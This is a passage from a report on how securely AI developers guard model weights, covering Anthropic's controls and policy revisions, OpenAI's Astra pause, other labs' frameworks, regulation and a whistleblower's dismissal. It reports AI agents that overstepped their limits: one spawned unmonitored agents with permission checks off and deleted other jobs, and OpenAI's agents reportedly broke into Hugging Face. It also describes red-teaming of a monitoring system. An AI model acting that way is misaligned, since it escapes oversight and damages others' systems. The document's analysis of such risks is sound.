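Most of these measures resemble what RAND recommends at SL2 and SL3. None matches the physically separate machines RAND recommends at SL4. The controls also protect better against hackers than against insiders. Anthropic sorts attacks into six categories: compromised devices, suppliers, physical attacks, cloud infrastructure, privilege escalation (turning a minor account into a powerful one) and data theft. It has no separate category, as RAND does, for bribing, coercing or planting staff, although the rule that a second person must approve access would hinder a lone employee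 who had taken a bribe.

Anthropic repeated the exercise in its August *Risk Report* (2026), where it also treated weight security as a barrier against its own models, alongside measures that confine a model to an isolated environment. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the cybersecurity blog rud.is, lists the same ten controls as in February. Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. This secrecy is sensible because a published weakness helps thieves, but it also prevents outsiders from telling a minor exception from a serious weakness.

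Anthropic again left sophisticated insiders and states with novel attacks out of scope, and added that no frontier developer, itself included, can stop them yet. Gupta reports the same admission. Anthropic cannot inspect its rivals' networks, and the claim makes it look no worse than they do, but the claim is consistent with what outside observers have said.

The company also expected the problem to get harder, for reasons that rud.is summarises. New computing capacity comes online at providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try. Models improve faster than defences, so they attract more sophisticated attackers than the company can reliably stop. As developers check customers more strictly and make distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison, so success with other safeguards can increase the need for weight security.

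Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can request an external review of the August assessment. It had not done so, according to the blogger thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, so nobody outside the company had confirmed at the Trust's request how well the controls work.

### Controls in use

The August assessment also shows how Anthropic's defences worked in real incidents, including the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview that Bloomberg revealed in April 2026. Contractors at data-labelling vendors, whose staff write and grade training examples, exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, which lets a program send requests to a model. According to rud.is, the key gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and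 closed the route the same day. It found that the contractors had not reached any weights or customer data.

The incident shows how long an intrusion can last before the company learns of it, but it is not evidence that the weights were easy to steal.

In another incident, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with little supervision, an open-ended job on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions caused it to launch further agents with their permission checks switched off, and the company's automated monitoring covered none of them. Staff found out because one agent deleted many other jobs. Anthropic has since added controls that it thinks would very likely have prevented this, but its after-the-fact monitoring still doesn't cover some employees and some activity on sensitive clusters. A METR staff member who spent three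 weeks attacking the monitoring system in February and March found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them.

A safeguard can also fail without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people working for Anthropic's human-feedback vendors used its models without the classifiers that block biological weapons information. The setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no worrying misuse. The failure did not expose the weights, but it is a reason to be cautious about any company's list of controls, since one of Anthropic's best-known protections was off for these users for eleven months before the company noticed.

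### Earlier estimates and the other developers

Outside observers have judged the labs' security several times since 2023, and their descriptions of the early years are worse than the December rating. In 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum where employees discussed the technical details of its models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, reasoning that the forum held no customer data, according to a 2024 New York Times report relayed in SweClockers' *Open AI hackat*. The forum was separate from OpenAI's other systems, and the hacker obtained no logins to them.

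When the story came out, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said that AI systems at the time probably could not be used to do great harm, a view consistent with modest security. A developer could hardly make that argument in 2026 about a model with Mythos's hacking skills.

In June 2024 the founders of Gladstone AI, a consultancy that had studied AI risks for the US State Department, said an insider had told them that a security official at one AI lab was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's work (The Washington Times, 2024). The official apparently assumed that a thief would make the stolen model public. The account is third-hand and the founders did not name the lab, so it is weak evidence about the industry, but it is an example of a company underestimating spies in good faith.

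In *Security*, a talk given on 30 May 2025, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving solidly towards SL3, that a few advanced ones might have begun some SL4 work, and that some were far behind. She said that this was her own estimate and that the companies do not state their levels publicly. She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware, including laptops, which breaks one of RAND's rules for SL2. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American labs to have the option of reaching SL5 within three years.

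Thiergart has an interest in showing that the labs need more security, since her group exists to provide it. But the December 2026 rating suggests that, if anything, she overestimated how secure the leaders were. Eighteen months after her talk, the reviews that the Financial Times described still put two of the best-known labs no higher than SL3. The two estimates are only loosely comparable, and a company can do a lot of work without moving up a level, because its level depends on the weakest part of its security.

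TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 study by the Gladstone founders. They found that the leading AI data centres were vulnerable to cheap sabotage that could disable them for months, and to attacks that steal models or spy on them. They thought that even the most advanced sites under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate project, were likely to have the same weaknesses. Edouard Harris, one of the founders, warned that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets" because nobody could refit them to the necessary standard. If he is right, developers have to decide how much security they want before they build, because changing their minds later would be far more expensive.

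The December ratings did not cover Google, Meta or xAI. Thiergart's estimate and Anthropic's statement that no frontier developer can stop the strongest attackers presumably apply to Google and xAI, but both describe developers as a group. Thiergart did use Google as an example of why a good reputation is no guarantee. Most people regard it as a leader in security, she said, yet one of its engineers had taken over 500 documents about chip design. Meta is harder to place on the scale because it has published the weights of many of its models.

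### People, money and lost time

Anthropic has disclosed the most concrete figure for effort on security, though it is a headcount and not a budget. In early April 2026 the company began a drive to harden its defences that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. It redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers stopped training new models to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work. In its 31 August account of the effort, Anthropic said most had done so by early summer.

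The company gave three reasons. Mythos had become attractive to well-resourced attackers. Staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that ordinary access controls and monitoring could not handle. And Anthropic was adding new computing infrastructure so quickly that a security team of fixed size could not keep up.

Some of the results bear directly on theft. Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, so staff must deliberately allow each connection. It also made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating, retired old shared systems, and improved its monitoring of its machines. By Nevo's argument about 50 trusted employees, cutting the number of people with access may help as much as any new technology.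 Anthropic did not publish how many people had access before or after the change.

The drive is the strongest evidence here that a developer will give up something it values for security. Delaying products and research is a greater sacrifice than stating concern, and the delays immediately hurt a company in a close commercial race. But the drive is limited evidence of Anthropic's beliefs, because the reassignment was temporary and only some of the 150 engineers worked on protecting the weights. Others improved reliability, which helps paying customers, or privacy, which protects the company from lawsuits. A company concerned only with its own losses might also have acted when its most valuable model became a more tempting target.

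Anthropic's post gives no spending figure and no number for its permanent security team, so outsiders cannot check the company against the 5% of staff that RAND recommends for security at SL3. At that rate, a company of 3,000 would need at least 150 permanent security staff. The summaries of OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times in Newsit and Politis contain no spending or staffing figures either. Without such numbers, it is hard to test a claim that security is a priority by comparing it with what the companies spend on research or chips.

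### What remains unfinished

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated on 19 October 2026, sets 1 July 2027 as the target for broadly hardening the company's systems against theft and tampering. Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of important improvements by then. In October it added goals for the physical security of data centres, which matter more now that the company is building its own.

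Anthropic is also testing much stronger protection. In May it reported that, after early discussions, it doubted that networks with no outside connection would be feasible within one or two years, and it postponed the first phase of its research into them to concentrate on improving its general security. By October it had built a prototype of how its main work would run under extreme security, including on isolated networks. Most of the effort went into measuring how much this would reduce productivity. The company did not work on matching physical security because it preferred to spend the time elsewhere. It plans to run some models for users in isolated environments soon and has begun adding the other necessary controls to its working systems.

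A second project checks that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, which would help reveal tampering. It does not prevent anyone from copying the weights.

Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that include AI itself. It expected to have met most of its safety goals by then, but its target for general security hardening is mid-2027. Such a model would be among the few that belong at SL5 on RAND's scale. If both dates hold, Anthropic could have a model that states would pay heavily to steal, several months before it finishes its planned security improvements.

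## What security did developers promise, and what happened when the promises fell due?

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties required protections to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would make a model dangerous. One example is the ability to help someone with a science degree build a biological weapon. The developer commits to a standard of security for any model that crosses a threshold, which Anthropic (2026) describes as an if-then commitment.

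Such a promise is useful evidence because the developer makes it before having a finished model waiting for release. The promise records how much protection the developer thought the danger would justify. When a model crosses the threshold, outsiders can compare the promised protection with what the developer does. If the developer rewrites the promise instead, they can look at when it did so and the reason it gave.

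How much anyone can check a promise depends on its wording. A precise promise names the attackers, sets a deadline and states what the company will give up if it misses the deadline. There must also be a way to tell when a model has crossed the threshold. In all the frameworks below, the developer judges its own compliance. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), for example, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the company's security met the standard, and told the board. The board could change the standard if the company published the change before it took effect.

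### Anthropic's promises in 2023

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its policy on 19 September 2023. It modelled its AI Safety Levels on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous germs. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe, defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For these models Anthropic promised security that would make non-state attackers unlikely to be able to steal the weights, and would prevent states from stealing them "without significant expense". It consulted the RAND researchers on the measures before their own study appeared. Anthropic worded the promise more strongly for the British government's AI safety summit, describing security such that non-state actors "cannot steal the weights".

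Anthropic accepted that the danger begins before release, so it promised to have the security in place before it trained such a model. If training ran ahead of security, the company would pause. It planned to test models at every fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods), and it aimed for the tests to give warning with a sixfold margin in effective compute before the threshold. If a model crossed the threshold in training anyway, the company would lock down the weights and senior staff would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls the pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

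The 2023 policy also included a rough plan for the next level, ASL-4, at which security would make theft "prohibitively costly" for states even if a significant number of employees, and the model itself, helped the thieves. Anthropic thought this might involve buildings that meet the standards of intelligence agencies, and said it would probably take new research and several years of planning. The company promised to define ASL-4 abilities, and tests for them, before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

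Anthropic also said in a footnote that the danger of other companies' models didn't make it acceptable for its own to be equally dangerous, because that reasoning would lead to a race to the bottom. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments.

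### Revisions before ASL-3 fell due

Anthropic's 2023 policy promised to make theft expensive for any state. In October 2024, Anthropic rewrote the policy to be less prescriptive and spelled out which attackers ASL-3 security should stop. By the time of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect on 31 March 2025, the standard covered states' broad, untargeted attempts but already left out targeted ones. Anthropic justified this by saying that further testing should confirm that its models would not meaningfully increase the excluded attackers' ability to do harm. As discussed above, that overlooks the chance that a state might lose the model or pass it on.

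Version 2.1 also dropped the promise to define each safety level before building models that needed the one below. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the reason was that abilities do not come grouped in neat levels, so the rule would add needless complexity. Anthropic had by then defined two higher capability thresholds, for weapons and for AI research, and said it would require, or expected to require, ASL-4 security for both, but it had not said what that security would consist of. About seven weeks after the change, it released its first ASL-3 model.

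The most disputed revision concerned insiders. In version 2.1, Anthropic promised controls against most insider risk and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders, a category that, as described above, includes any engineer who handles the weights. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3.

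Under the policy, if a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic could not provide it, the company could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else. If no interim measure would do, Anthropic said it would delete the weights and pause training of any model at least as capable. A company facing those consequences has a strong reason to examine the wording of the standard closely.

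Critics concluded that Anthropic changed the clause because it couldn't meet the old one. They add that the exclusion may leave out more than disloyal staff. Many attackers can break into an employee's accounts, so a company that is vulnerable to its insiders may be vulnerable to those attackers too. This second point depends on how one reads the text. Anthropic kept criminal gangs and corporate spies within the standard, so the text could be read as still requiring the company to stop a gang that hijacks an engineer's login, though not a disloyal engineer.

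Anthropic explained in its log that the dangers behind ASL-3 did not warrant protection against either kind of excluded insider. It thought the biological threat came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which a universal jailbreak (one that works on any question) was more likely to cause than a theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they hardly affected the risk. ASL-3 security was also required for models able to do the work of a junior AI researcher, but there the main worry was sabotage by the model rather than theft.

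Part of this explanation is persuasive. Many more people can type a prompt than can copy a file of several terabytes out of a guarded system, so the jailbreak is probably the more common danger. But the company can patch a jailbreak, while it cannot recall weights that an employee has sold or published. The danger had not changed either, since the threshold for biological weapons has the same wording in versions 2.1 and 2.2, which came out six weeks apart. In its February 2026 risk report, as noted above, Anthropic instead blamed insufficient investment in security. Both reasons may be true. The later one makes the critics' suspicion more plausible but does not prove that Anthropic had failed the older test.

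Versions 2.1 and 2.2 also contain one of the few numbers in any framework. Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to require roughly 5–10% of its employees to do security or "security-adjacent" work. RAND's 5% for SL3 is at the bottom of that range, and the term "security-adjacent" is loose enough to allow a generous count.

### From commitments to goals

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its whole Responsible Scaling Policy. The old policy, as summarised in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) divided the old commitments into two lists. The first sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals. The second describes what the whole industry would have to do to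 keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic declined to commit to following it unilaterally. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals on which the company will publicly grade itself but which are "not hard commitments".

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported was also inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time the trial ended. Second, governments had acted slowly and turned towards competitiveness. Third, the protections in the higher levels were very hard for one company to provide and might prove "outright impossible to implement without collective action".

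The collective action argument is that a careful company may make the world less safe by pausing to improve its security while others carry on. The public faces the combined risk from all developers, and the pause would leave the least careful ones to set the pace. The company would also fall behind, and could then no longer do safety research on the strongest models or influence policy.

When several developers have equally capable models, one developer can do little alone to prevent weight theft, because a thief can choose the easiest target. Suppose three developers have such models, and each has a 30% chance of losing its weights to a state in a given year. The chance that at least one loses them is about 66%. If one developer cuts its own risk to 5%, that chance falls only to 53%. If all three do, it falls to 14%. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the models being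 equally useful to steal. When one developer is well ahead, its security matters far more than anyone else's.

In 2023 Anthropic rejected this kind of reasoning because it would start a race to the bottom. By version 2.1 the company had softened its position, saying it might lower its requirements, but only if a rival crossed a threshold, or was about to, without comparable protections. Anthropic lowered them in version 3.0 while conceding that this situation "has not yet arisen", because it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic would have kept its older promise if it had come due.

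The evidence Anthropic cited on feasibility also supports less than it may seem to. Anthropic quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible", but its own recommendation for the most dangerous models in the same policy is about SL4. Only nine months earlier, Anthropic had called its required safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning", in a document that required protection from states for models that dramatically speed up AI research. The company may have learned more about the difficulty in those nine months, but it had not yet had to provide that protection, since none of its models had officially crossed the threshold.

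Some critics had valued the old policy because they thought it bound the company. Anthropic can fairly answer that it had always kept the right to amend the policy. It also considered defining ASL-4 so loosely that it could easily comply, but said that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. When it changed the insider clause in May 2025, the company weakened its standard and continued to say that it complied. In February 2026 it left a demanding standard in print and stopped promising to meet it, which is less reassuring to the public but easier for outsiders to see.

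### What version 3.4 recommends and what Anthropic plans

The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 keeps the same division. The table compares it with the May 2025 requirements, whose thresholds cover similar dangers in different words.

| Danger | Anthropic's requirement, May 2025 | Recommendation for the industry, July 2026 | Anthropic's own plan, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 security | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Keep or improve ASL-3 protections |
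| Helping expert teams to develop new weapons | ASL-4 security expected, details to follow | Roughly SL4 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over more kinds of use |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up AI research | At least ASL-4 security, against theft by states | Roughly SL4, and protection even from insiders with the fullest access | "Moonshot" security research; logs of all critical development work, which AI searches for threats |

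For known weapons, Anthropic plans to do more than it asks of the industry. Its industry recommendation for these weapons mentions only opportunistic thieves, the kind of attackers SL2 should stop.

For new weapons, by contrast, the minimum security Anthropic promises is lower than the threat calls for. The threat it describes is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading universities, which would use the model in place of a world-class specialist. SL4 on RAND's scale is meant to stop attackers with budgets of that size, so the recommended security matches the threat. Anthropic itself promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, along with advice to policymakers on how to detect these threats early.

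The "moonshot" promise applies only to automated research. The company says it will pay for and complete projects exploring unconventional ways to protect weights from the world's best-resourced attackers. Completing the projects would fulfil the promise even if they found no practical method. Anthropic says it will try not to lower its roadmap goals merely because it cannot reach them, so the postponements described above are an early test of the new system.

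Another part of the recommendation would require less security if governments cooperated. Anthropic says that developers should defend against the strongest plausible attackers who are not subject to a credible safety regime, and that members of such a regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. If the United States and China both joined the same regime, the strongest remaining attacker might be far weaker. No such regime exists, so for now the recommendation is to defend against the most capable states.

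Anthropic has also changed its threshold for automated research. In February 2026 it set the threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Since July, a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress as a whole doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling is a demanding test because progress compounds. If progress normally multiplies a model's effective training effort by nine in a year, doubling the pace would fit two years' growth into one and multiply it by 81.

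In July Anthropic also clarified that the second test is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but something else, such as a chip shortage, keeps the overall pace of progress level. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and the rule makes sense for that purpose. It works less well as a trigger for security, because a state that stole the model would gain a tool that greatly speeds up research, whatever the pace of progress in the United States. Anthropic accepts that earlier thresholds with lighter requirements might be sensible, but has not added any.

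Anthropic still makes two promises to delay development, both conditional on its rivals. If it has clear evidence that it alone will soon have a model past the automated-research threshold, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it can do the same. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. Security is especially hard to judge from outside, because every company has good reason to hide its weaknesses. In a note on version 3.1, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, but this does not commit it to pausing.

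### OpenAI and the Astra pause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, uses two levels of danger, High and Critical. A model is Critical in hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It is Critical in AI research if it can produce an improvement as large as that between two generations of OpenAI's models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months.

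For High models, OpenAI requires security controls described by theme, and it promises to share audit results internally and summarise them publicly. It does not name the attackers the controls should stop, so the standard could weaken without any visible edit. Outsiders can notice that insiders have dropped out of Anthropic's standard because its wording specifies the attackers it covers. Critics have guessed that OpenAI's requirements amount to SL2 or slightly better. When OpenAI began treating its models as High for biological weapons in 2025, it said it had sufficiently minimised the risk, but again did not say which attackers it expected to keep out.

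OpenAI's 2025 framework left the security standard for models at the Critical level to be specified later. Until then, OpenAI was to halt further development of any such model. Like Anthropic, it allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would have to confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the risk. It would then announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

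Reuters reported on 7 August 2026 that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach that level in cybersecurity. According to Axios, the company said it would limit the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI began a restricted release on 3 September.

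The pause is the clearest case of a developer stopping work on its most valuable model because its controls were inadequate. The restriction covered work inside the company, where weights would be stolen from, and OpenAI imposed it when it could say only that the danger was possible. A company indifferent to the danger would probably have waited until it was proven.

The pause is weaker evidence about theft. Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had found that a large group of its AI agents had probably broken into Hugging Face during a test, so the strengthened controls may have been meant as much to contain the model as to stop thieves. The pause also covered only work that did not meet the controls. OpenAI wrote those controls itself, and Axios reported the same month that the company was going to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders therefore saw OpenAI stop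 some of its work, change its rules and release the model within about four weeks. Whether the release honoured the 2025 promise depends on what Critical security standard OpenAI had settled on by then and whether it met that standard, which only an auditor with access could establish.

### Google, xAI and Meta

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has always presented its security levels as recommendations, and it is the only one of these developers to have based its framework on RAND's scale. In 2025 it recommended about SL2 for models that could help people of modest means with biological weapons or hacking, about SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost, and about SL3 for models slightly less capable than that. Google described the levels as advice to the whole industry that would reduce the risk to society only if every relevant company followed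 it. It also said that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar protections.

Google made no promise as strong as Anthropic's in 2023, so it has had less to take back. Anthropic's version 3 resembles Google's approach, in that both companies say what the world needs and make their own conduct partly conditional on everyone else's. Only Google's lowest recommendation, SL2, clearly fell due. In 2025 the company said that its most capable model might have dangerous biological abilities and that it had SL2 security in place. Few people doubted that it had SL2, since a large technology company would want it for ordinary commercial reasons. For the same reason, having SL2 is weak evidence of how much Google fears its models.

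xAI claimed more. In 2025 it said that its security was sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing its critical model information. That would be close to SL3, about the level that Anthropic and OpenAI were still struggling to reach in late 2026 after a longer effort. xAI published no evidence for the claim, and critics found it very implausible. Its framework at the time made no promises about security for more dangerous models, so xAI had made a statement about the present that outsiders could not verify and no statement about the future that they could later check.

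Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) also has High and Critical levels. At the Critical level, Meta would stop development, restrict the model to a small number of experts, and protect it from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial condition lets Meta weigh its business against the danger at the level where the danger is greatest. Other developers make the same trade-off, but Meta wrote it into the requirement.

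### Where a requirement held and where it gave way

Most of the promises developers kept were inexpensive to meet. Anthropic says its policy forced it to build better classifiers against weapons requests, and that it could introduce ASL-3 safeguards on its own at reasonable cost. It also treated Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model while still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold. Without a prior commitment, a company in that position could easily have assumed the model had not crossed it.

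The promises that did not hold would have interfered with how researchers work. Protecting weights from a trusted engineer means restricting the people who build the models, and protecting them from a state means slowing everyone down. Anthropic changed its promise about insiders days before it was due, and its promise about states perhaps a year or more before. A company that expects to break a promise does better to say so early, because others then have time to respond. But if it revises the promise early, outsiders lose the chance to see whether it would have chosen the promise or its product.

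Astra does not fit this pattern, because the pause held up work on OpenAI's newest model during a close commercial race. OpenAI was responding to an attack that had already happened to a named victim, not to a possible future theft. This suggests developers tighten security more readily after an embarrassing incident than in response to a forecast. If so, weak protection against states may be due less to leaders doubting their own warnings than to organisations finding it hard to act before anything has gone wrong.

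A published commitment's value as a costly signal depends partly on how easily the company can withdraw it. In CSET's terms, the 2023 pause commitment tied Anthropic's hands, but the company withdrew it by a vote of its own board, after consulting its Long-Term Benefit Trust. This hurt its reputation somewhat, and sceptics will probably trust its future promises less.

### What the law requires

Laws could make such promises harder to withdraw. GovAI notes that the companies' frameworks became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic welcomes this and says these rules have started to require developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

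Lawmakers have so far not written RAND's numbered security levels into law. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised transfer by outsiders or their own staff. Each company chooses its own level of security, but the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a company fails to follow its published framework. The penalty makes companies' promises more reliable, but also gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic addresses the law in a separate compliance document and describes its scaling policy as voluntary.

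The European Union's AI Act requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical sites that hold them. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers that the model's current and expected abilities make likely. The required security starts at about SL3 on RAND's scale and rises with the model's abilities. The code exempts models that are less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since a thief would have no reason to steal them.

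Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these rules, and Meta refused to sign. The code's requirement on insiders fits poorly with the exclusion in Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, though Anthropic could satisfy the code by doing more than ASL-3 requires. Anthropic says it will respond in other documents where the law goes further than its policy.

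In August 2026, when its powers to enforce these rules began, the Commission made requests about security practices. A company can answer a newspaper by saying only that security is a core priority, but under the Act it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it gives the Commission incorrect or misleading information.

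## What happened to insiders who said security was too weak?

Employees can see security gaps that outsiders can only guess at. When an employee complains, the leaders' response is some evidence of how seriously they take theft, since closing a gap takes more time and money than ignoring the complaint. The best-documented complaint came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, two months before he published *Lock Down the Labs*. He and the company agree that he raised security concerns, but they disagree about whether this led to his firing.

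### The memo and the warning

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on "superalignment", a project to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. He gave his account in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and most of the details come from him alone.

He said that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of senior leaders, who mostly told him it was helpful. A few weeks later the company suffered what he called a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members.

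By his account, he learned within days that the leadership was very unhappy with him, apparently because the board had pressed them about security. Human resources (HR) gave him an official warning for sending the memo to the board. He said the HR employee told him that worrying about spying by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive. He conceded that he had probably not been at his most diplomatic.

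OpenAI's HR department had some reason to be careful, although the remark about racism sounds absurd as Aschenbrenner tells it. Harris and Harris (2025) say in *America's Superintelligence Project* that a large fraction of the researchers at leading American labs are Chinese nationals, and federal and Californian law forbid OpenAI to turn people away because of their nationality. A memo about Chinese spying could easily cast suspicion on innocent colleagues. Without the text of Aschenbrenner's memo, outsiders can't tell whether it did. But he complains that HR warned him for going to the board, and better wording would not have changed that.

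Patel said in OpenAI's defence that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the chain of command. But he then countered that the board needed to know about problems like this one, because it was supposed to make sure that OpenAI followed its mission. This argument is stronger for OpenAI than it would be for most companies, because its board belonged to a nonprofit that existed to pursue the mission.

### The dismissal

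Aschenbrenner said that in the spring of 2024 a company lawyer took him aside for a conversation that quickly turned hostile. The lawyer asked for his views on the progress of AI and on how much security artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can) would need. The lawyer also asked about his team's loyalty and what he had done in November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and soon had to take him back. Most employees had signed a letter calling on the board to resign, but Aschenbrenner had not.

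OpenAI then searched Aschenbrenner's digital records and found what it called a leak. According to Aschenbrenner, this was a document of his ideas about the safety and security measures AGI would require, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said that staff did this all the time, that he had removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and that a link to internal slides did not work for outsiders. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He replied that OpenAI had already publicly announced a four-year planning horizon.

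The company also said that he had been unforthcoming, because he could not at first remember who had received the document, and that he had discussed policy with outsiders in ways it disliked. But he said the company told him this was "a firing and not a warning" because he had already been warned over the security memo.

Aschenbrenner's first shares were about to vest. He said that OpenAI still offered him the equity, worth close to $1 million, if he signed an exit agreement, and he refused so that he could speak freely. Giving up that much money makes it more likely that he believed what he was saying, but not that he remembered private conversations accurately.

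### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois, told the New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that raising them "did not lead to his separation". Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents* carries the fullest version of her statement, in which she also disputed his description of the company's security. She did not mention the HR warning or the contents of the alleged leak. OpenAI had not replied to a request for comment when Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reported his account in June 2024.

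The first report of Aschenbrenner's dismissal is closer to the company's version. The Information, relying on one person with knowledge of the matter, reported that OpenAI had fired him and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, and that it was unclear what they had leaked. Izmailov worked on models' reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. Two dismissals for the same reason look like a crackdown on leaks. But The Information also described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman, and Aschenbrenner later called his dismissal politically motivated. If company politics was the real reason, the case is evidence about loyalty and has little to do with theft.

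Former colleagues disagree about him. For *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, Goldman (2025) spoke to more than a dozen people who knew him. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with him at OpenAI, admired his readiness to take responsibility for stalled projects. A current OpenAI researcher said he was harsh with senior staff "to a degree I found alarming". Two people said they overheard him at a party telling the head of another AI company how many chips OpenAI had. Both men denied it through spokespeople. The alleged remark played no part in his dismissal, but it is a reason not to assume that OpenAI invented its worries about his discretion.

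He also had a financial motive by the time he spoke. He launched an investment fund the same month he published his essays, and by October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. The fund profits if investors agree with him that AGI is near. It gains much less if they believe OpenAI guards its secrets badly, so this motive gives little reason to doubt his account of the memo in particular.

### The intrusion of 2023

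The dates make it doubtful that the break-in at OpenAI's staff forum, which became public a month after the interview, prompted Aschenbrenner to go to the board. Some accounts say it did, including *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024), which says the breach led him to send the memo.

According to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), The Star's reprint of the New York Times report, executives told staff about the intrusion at a meeting in April 2023. Bourgeois said that OpenAI dealt with the intrusion and told its board about it before Aschenbrenner joined, which is plausible because the company announced the superalignment team only in July. By Aschenbrenner's own account, however, the incident came a few weeks after his memo, when he was already an employee.

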